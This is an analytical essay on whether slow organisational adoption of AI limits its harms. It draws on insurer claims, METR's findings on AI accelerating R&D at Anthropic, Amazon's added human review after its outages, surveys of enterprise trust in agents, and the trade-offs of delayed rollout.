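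How much harm a slow rollout prevents depends on whether people discover a fault after a certain time or after a certain number of errors. Suppose claims software wrongly refuses one claim in 200, and each insurer that uses it handles 10,000 claims a year. If investigators need six months to find the fault, one insurer refuses 25 valid claims before then and twenty insurers refuse 500. But if they find it only after 25 wrongful refusals, slow adoption doesn't reduce the harm, because twenty insurers would reach that number in nine days instead of the six months one insurer would take. Lawsuits, audits and technical standards take months or years however many people are harmed, so a slow rollout probably limits the damage before they take effect.

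The argument also holds only if adoption is slow where the risks are, organizations use the extra time to build oversight, and competition doesn't lead them to remove existing checks in the meantime.

### Risks that arrive without delay

The slow spread of modern AI doesn't protect people from older software. Cigna's doctors reportedly refused claims in bulk using a system much simpler than modern AI, so it isn't very reassuring that many important decisions still rely on simple statistics.

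Criminals can also move faster than the organizations they attack. A fraudster can forge a receipt with AI today, while an insurer might take two years to install a claims assistant. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan concede that an attacker can cause harm without going through slow organizational adoption. They are replying to the writer Derek Thompson, who accepts that AI will change the labour market slowly but fears that it will quickly become dangerous in areas such as hacking and biology. They argue that society should become more resilient, for example by helping hospitals and power grids find weaknesses in their software. That may be the right remedy, but it relies on stronger defences rather than slow adoption.

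Companies that build AI also face less delay than their customers. They control their own data and don't have to vet an outside supplier, and software can check many of their results. Anthropic made auto mode the default for all its own use of Claude Code while its enterprise customers still had to opt in. *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook* (Bishop, 2026) describes a team at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, that took an open-source AI model from concept to public release in less than a week.

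METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the most detailed outside evidence on a developer. METR's staff spent 11 weeks examining internal data, interviewed about 15 employees, and concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's underlying estimate as 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), falling to 1.4 times when METR includes models from other developers.

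METR attributes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration in model improvement to AI, though it is unsure of the figure. It is confident that growth in computing power doesn't explain the acceleration, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR measured how quickly models improved rather than how quickly staff put them to use, so this is only indirect evidence that developers face less friction. But a company that had to wait a year for each new tool would be unlikely to get this much help from AI.

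Faster development also makes customers' tests go out of date sooner. Suppose an insurer takes a year to measure how many of its assistant's errors the handlers catch. If models were improving twice as fast as before, that year would bring as much progress as two years used to. The insurer could keep the assistant it had tested, or switch to a better one and start measuring again.

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reaches the more alarming conclusion that Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration". The threshold requires progress at twice the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Anthropic said in an amended securities filing on 10 November that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Cotra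 adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) take seriously the possibility that AI could automate its own development, but still expect people and organizations to set the pace of social change. They point out that most tests of how well AI does research use tasks whose results are easy to verify. When they had agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers.

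Part of this disagreement is about where deployment begins. Slow adoption by customers provides some protection if the risk begins when they use a model on real cases, but hardly any if it begins when a developer uses the model to help build its successor. In the second case, the checks that matter are the developer's internal ones, which may lag too. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

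### What Amazon did after its outages

Amazon is a good test of whether organizations learn from failures, because it reviews every outage and has pushed its engineers to use AI. After a December 2025 incident involving its AI coding tool Kiro, Amazon announced mandatory peer review for access to production systems. It said the incident was small but that it still wanted to learn from it. This response is close to what the slow-diffusion argument predicts.

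In March 2026, Amazon's retail website had four high-severity incidents in a week, including one in which customers couldn't check out for about six hours. *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that senior engineers would have to sign off on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. Amazon denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. It said that only one of the incidents involved such a tool, and that an engineer had followed bad advice the tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki. It also said that none of the incidents involved AI-written code.

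Internal documents suggest that managers were more worried than the public statement implied. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, describes two versions of a briefing that the Financial Times had seen. The earlier version listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, but someone deleted that reference before the meeting. CNBC reported that Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge, had promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shop.

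Amazon then began a 90-day "code safety reset" covering 335 critical systems, according to NDTV, which cites a Business Insider report on internal documents. Engineers had to get two reviews and document each change before deploying it. If this rule applied to every change, whether a person or AI wrote it, Amazon could truthfully deny singling out engineers who use AI. The reported senior sign-off remains unconfirmed, but there is fairly good evidence that Amazon responded to the outages with more human review.

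It is unclear whether the additional review is a meaningful check. None of these accounts includes the share of errors it catches, and a second reviewer who sees only the code might not notice that its author relied on an old wiki page. Correcting the page would help more, and Amazon says it updated its internal guidance. The company had also cut about 30,000 corporate jobs in the preceding months. Many of the people cut were managers, so the cuts don't show that Amazon was short of code reviewers, but two reviews per change still take up employees' time.

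### A sudden fall in companies' trust in agents

A survey by the technology news site VentureBeat seems to show many more companies becoming cautious. VentureBeat asked whether they let AI agents make certain changes to live systems based on automated tests alone, or are preparing to within a year. Plumb (2026) reports in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* that the combined share fell from 75% in July 2026 to 56% in August among organizations that use autonomous agents. The share that expected to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

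The August survey had 140 respondents, of whom 16% had no such agents, so the 56% is a share of about 118 people. If July's figure also came from about 118 people, the 95% confidence interval for the drop is roughly 7 to 31 percentage points. With only 50 people in July, it would still be about 4 to 34 points, so random variation alone is unlikely to explain the drop.

But that calculation assumes random samples, and VentureBeat surveyed two separate, self-selected groups of its readers and panel members. People with the final say over AI purchases made up 44% of respondents in July and 53% in August. Among these people, the share also fell, from 88% to 61%, which Plumb takes as evidence that the different mix of respondents doesn't explain the change. But this only rules out the difference in purchasing authority. Reported use of OpenAI's evaluation tools rose from 31% to 59% in the same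 month, much faster than companies normally adopt new tools. The August group probably differed in other ways too, so the survey is weak evidence that companies changed their minds.

Survey evidence suggests that organizations have AI failures to learn from. Among organizations that test their AI before deployment, 61% reported that at least one agent or AI feature had passed the tests and then failed in front of customers in the past year. The survey doesn't establish that these failures made anyone more cautious.

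Respondents' spending plans did not reflect their caution either. In July, 31% expected human review to grow more than any other reliability investment, and in August 30% did. The question covered only the largest increase, so companies may still be hiring reviewers. But if a company promises to keep human approval without paying for more review, that review will become nominal as its agents produce more changes.

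Governments haven't always used the time well either. The EU postponed its main oversight duties partly because the technical standards were late. Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to invest in resilience but call the record so far "underwhelming", which they blame on the US federal government's struggles with ordinary policymaking.

### Pressure from boards and adoption targets

Competition can shorten the delay or weaken the checks during it. Peck reports that chief executives face growing pressure from their boards to get value from their AI spending. A manager who spends three months testing reviewers with planted errors has no savings to show the board, while one who launches the system with the same reviewers and twice the volume does, at least until missed errors come to light.

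Amazon recently softened its demands. In *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, Terkowitz (2026) told the company's engineers that results matter more than which tools they use, and that an engineer whose work doesn't benefit from AI has made "a finding, not a failing" (quoted by Neely, 2026, in *A finding, not a failing (Amazon)*). Terkowitz also called adoption rates a deeply flawed measure, but recommended watching the bottom tenth of AI adoption to find teams that aren't embracing the tools, and warned that people who don't adopt them are falling behind. Neely points out that engineers may keep bad news about a tool private if adoption figures affect their careers. That would remove one way an organization learns from small failures.

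Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that regulation already limits how fast AI is adopted in high-stakes work, and that it binds competitors too. This is true of medical devices, which need a regulator's approval. It is less true where the law requires only that a person take part, because competition can still reduce the time that person gets for each case.

Competition is most likely to preserve checks on errors that cost the company money. Amazon loses sales whenever customers can't check out, so it has good reason to slow its engineers down after an outage. But an insurer that wrongly refuses a claim saves money unless the customer objects. Its rivals can see its lower costs but not its wrongful refusals, so competition gives them a reason to copy its quick claim reviews.

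The pressure to adopt isn't constant, though. Peck also reports that companies outside the technology sector are pulling back because AI hasn't paid off. These companies have more time to build oversight, but disappointing results make it harder to fund better reviewers.

### What waiting costs

Delay also keeps better systems out of use. Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing change "can buy valuable time", but object to treating the status quo as a goal in itself. They cite resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers, and bans on legal advice from AI. They also argue that people who point out how long clinical trials take should go on to ask whether trials could become faster and more efficient.

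Breast screening gives an idea of how much is lost when adoption is slow. In the Swedish trial, radiologists with AI support found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women than the usual two radiologists did without it. A programme that screens 100,000 women a year and postpones such a system for a year would find about 140 fewer cancers that year, though the next screening would find many of them.

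Anthropic's rollout of auto mode shows both a benefit and a drawback of delay. In August 2026, Anthropic gave customers on its individual and Team plans a week's notice before auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions, which would then stop asking for approval of each action. Enterprise customers kept the old default for the time being, "giving admins time to review the change". Their administrators could also adopt auto mode early, set a different default for the whole organization or switch auto mode off. Garner Health made it the default for all 550 employees. In October, when Anthropic announced auto mode for most of its other apps, it still promised to email enterprise administrators before the default changed for their organizations.

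An administrator could use those weeks to test the classifier on the company's own systems and list actions it must never allow. Meanwhile, developers who hadn't switched would keep approving commands by hand. In Anthropic's experiment, testers stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands and the classifier stopped 89%. At those rates, a company whose developers encountered 100 such commands during the delay would let through about 75 more than with auto mode, or fewer if its developers were more careful than the testers. The smaller companies on Team plans avoided most of this added risk but had less time to find out whether auto mode suited them.

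Waiting is therefore worthwhile only if the organization is likely to learn something that changes its decision. Suppose an insurer's handlers make 50 wrong decisions a month. With a new assistant, they would normally make 30, but a hidden fault could raise the number to 150, and the insurer would need six months to discover it in live use. A two-month test would reveal the fault, in which case the insurer would keep its present process. With these invented figures, customers would receive the following number of wrong decisions on average over six months:

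| Insurer's choice | If the chance of a fault is 20% | If the chance of a fault is 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Launch at once | 324 | 216 |
| Test for two months, then decide | 236 | 224 |
| Wait six months without testing | 300 | 300 |

Testing is clearly best when a fault is fairly likely, while launching at once is slightly better when a fault is unlikely. Waiting without a test is never the best choice. The test has to include the people who will use the system, because the fault may lie in how readily handlers accept bad drafts.
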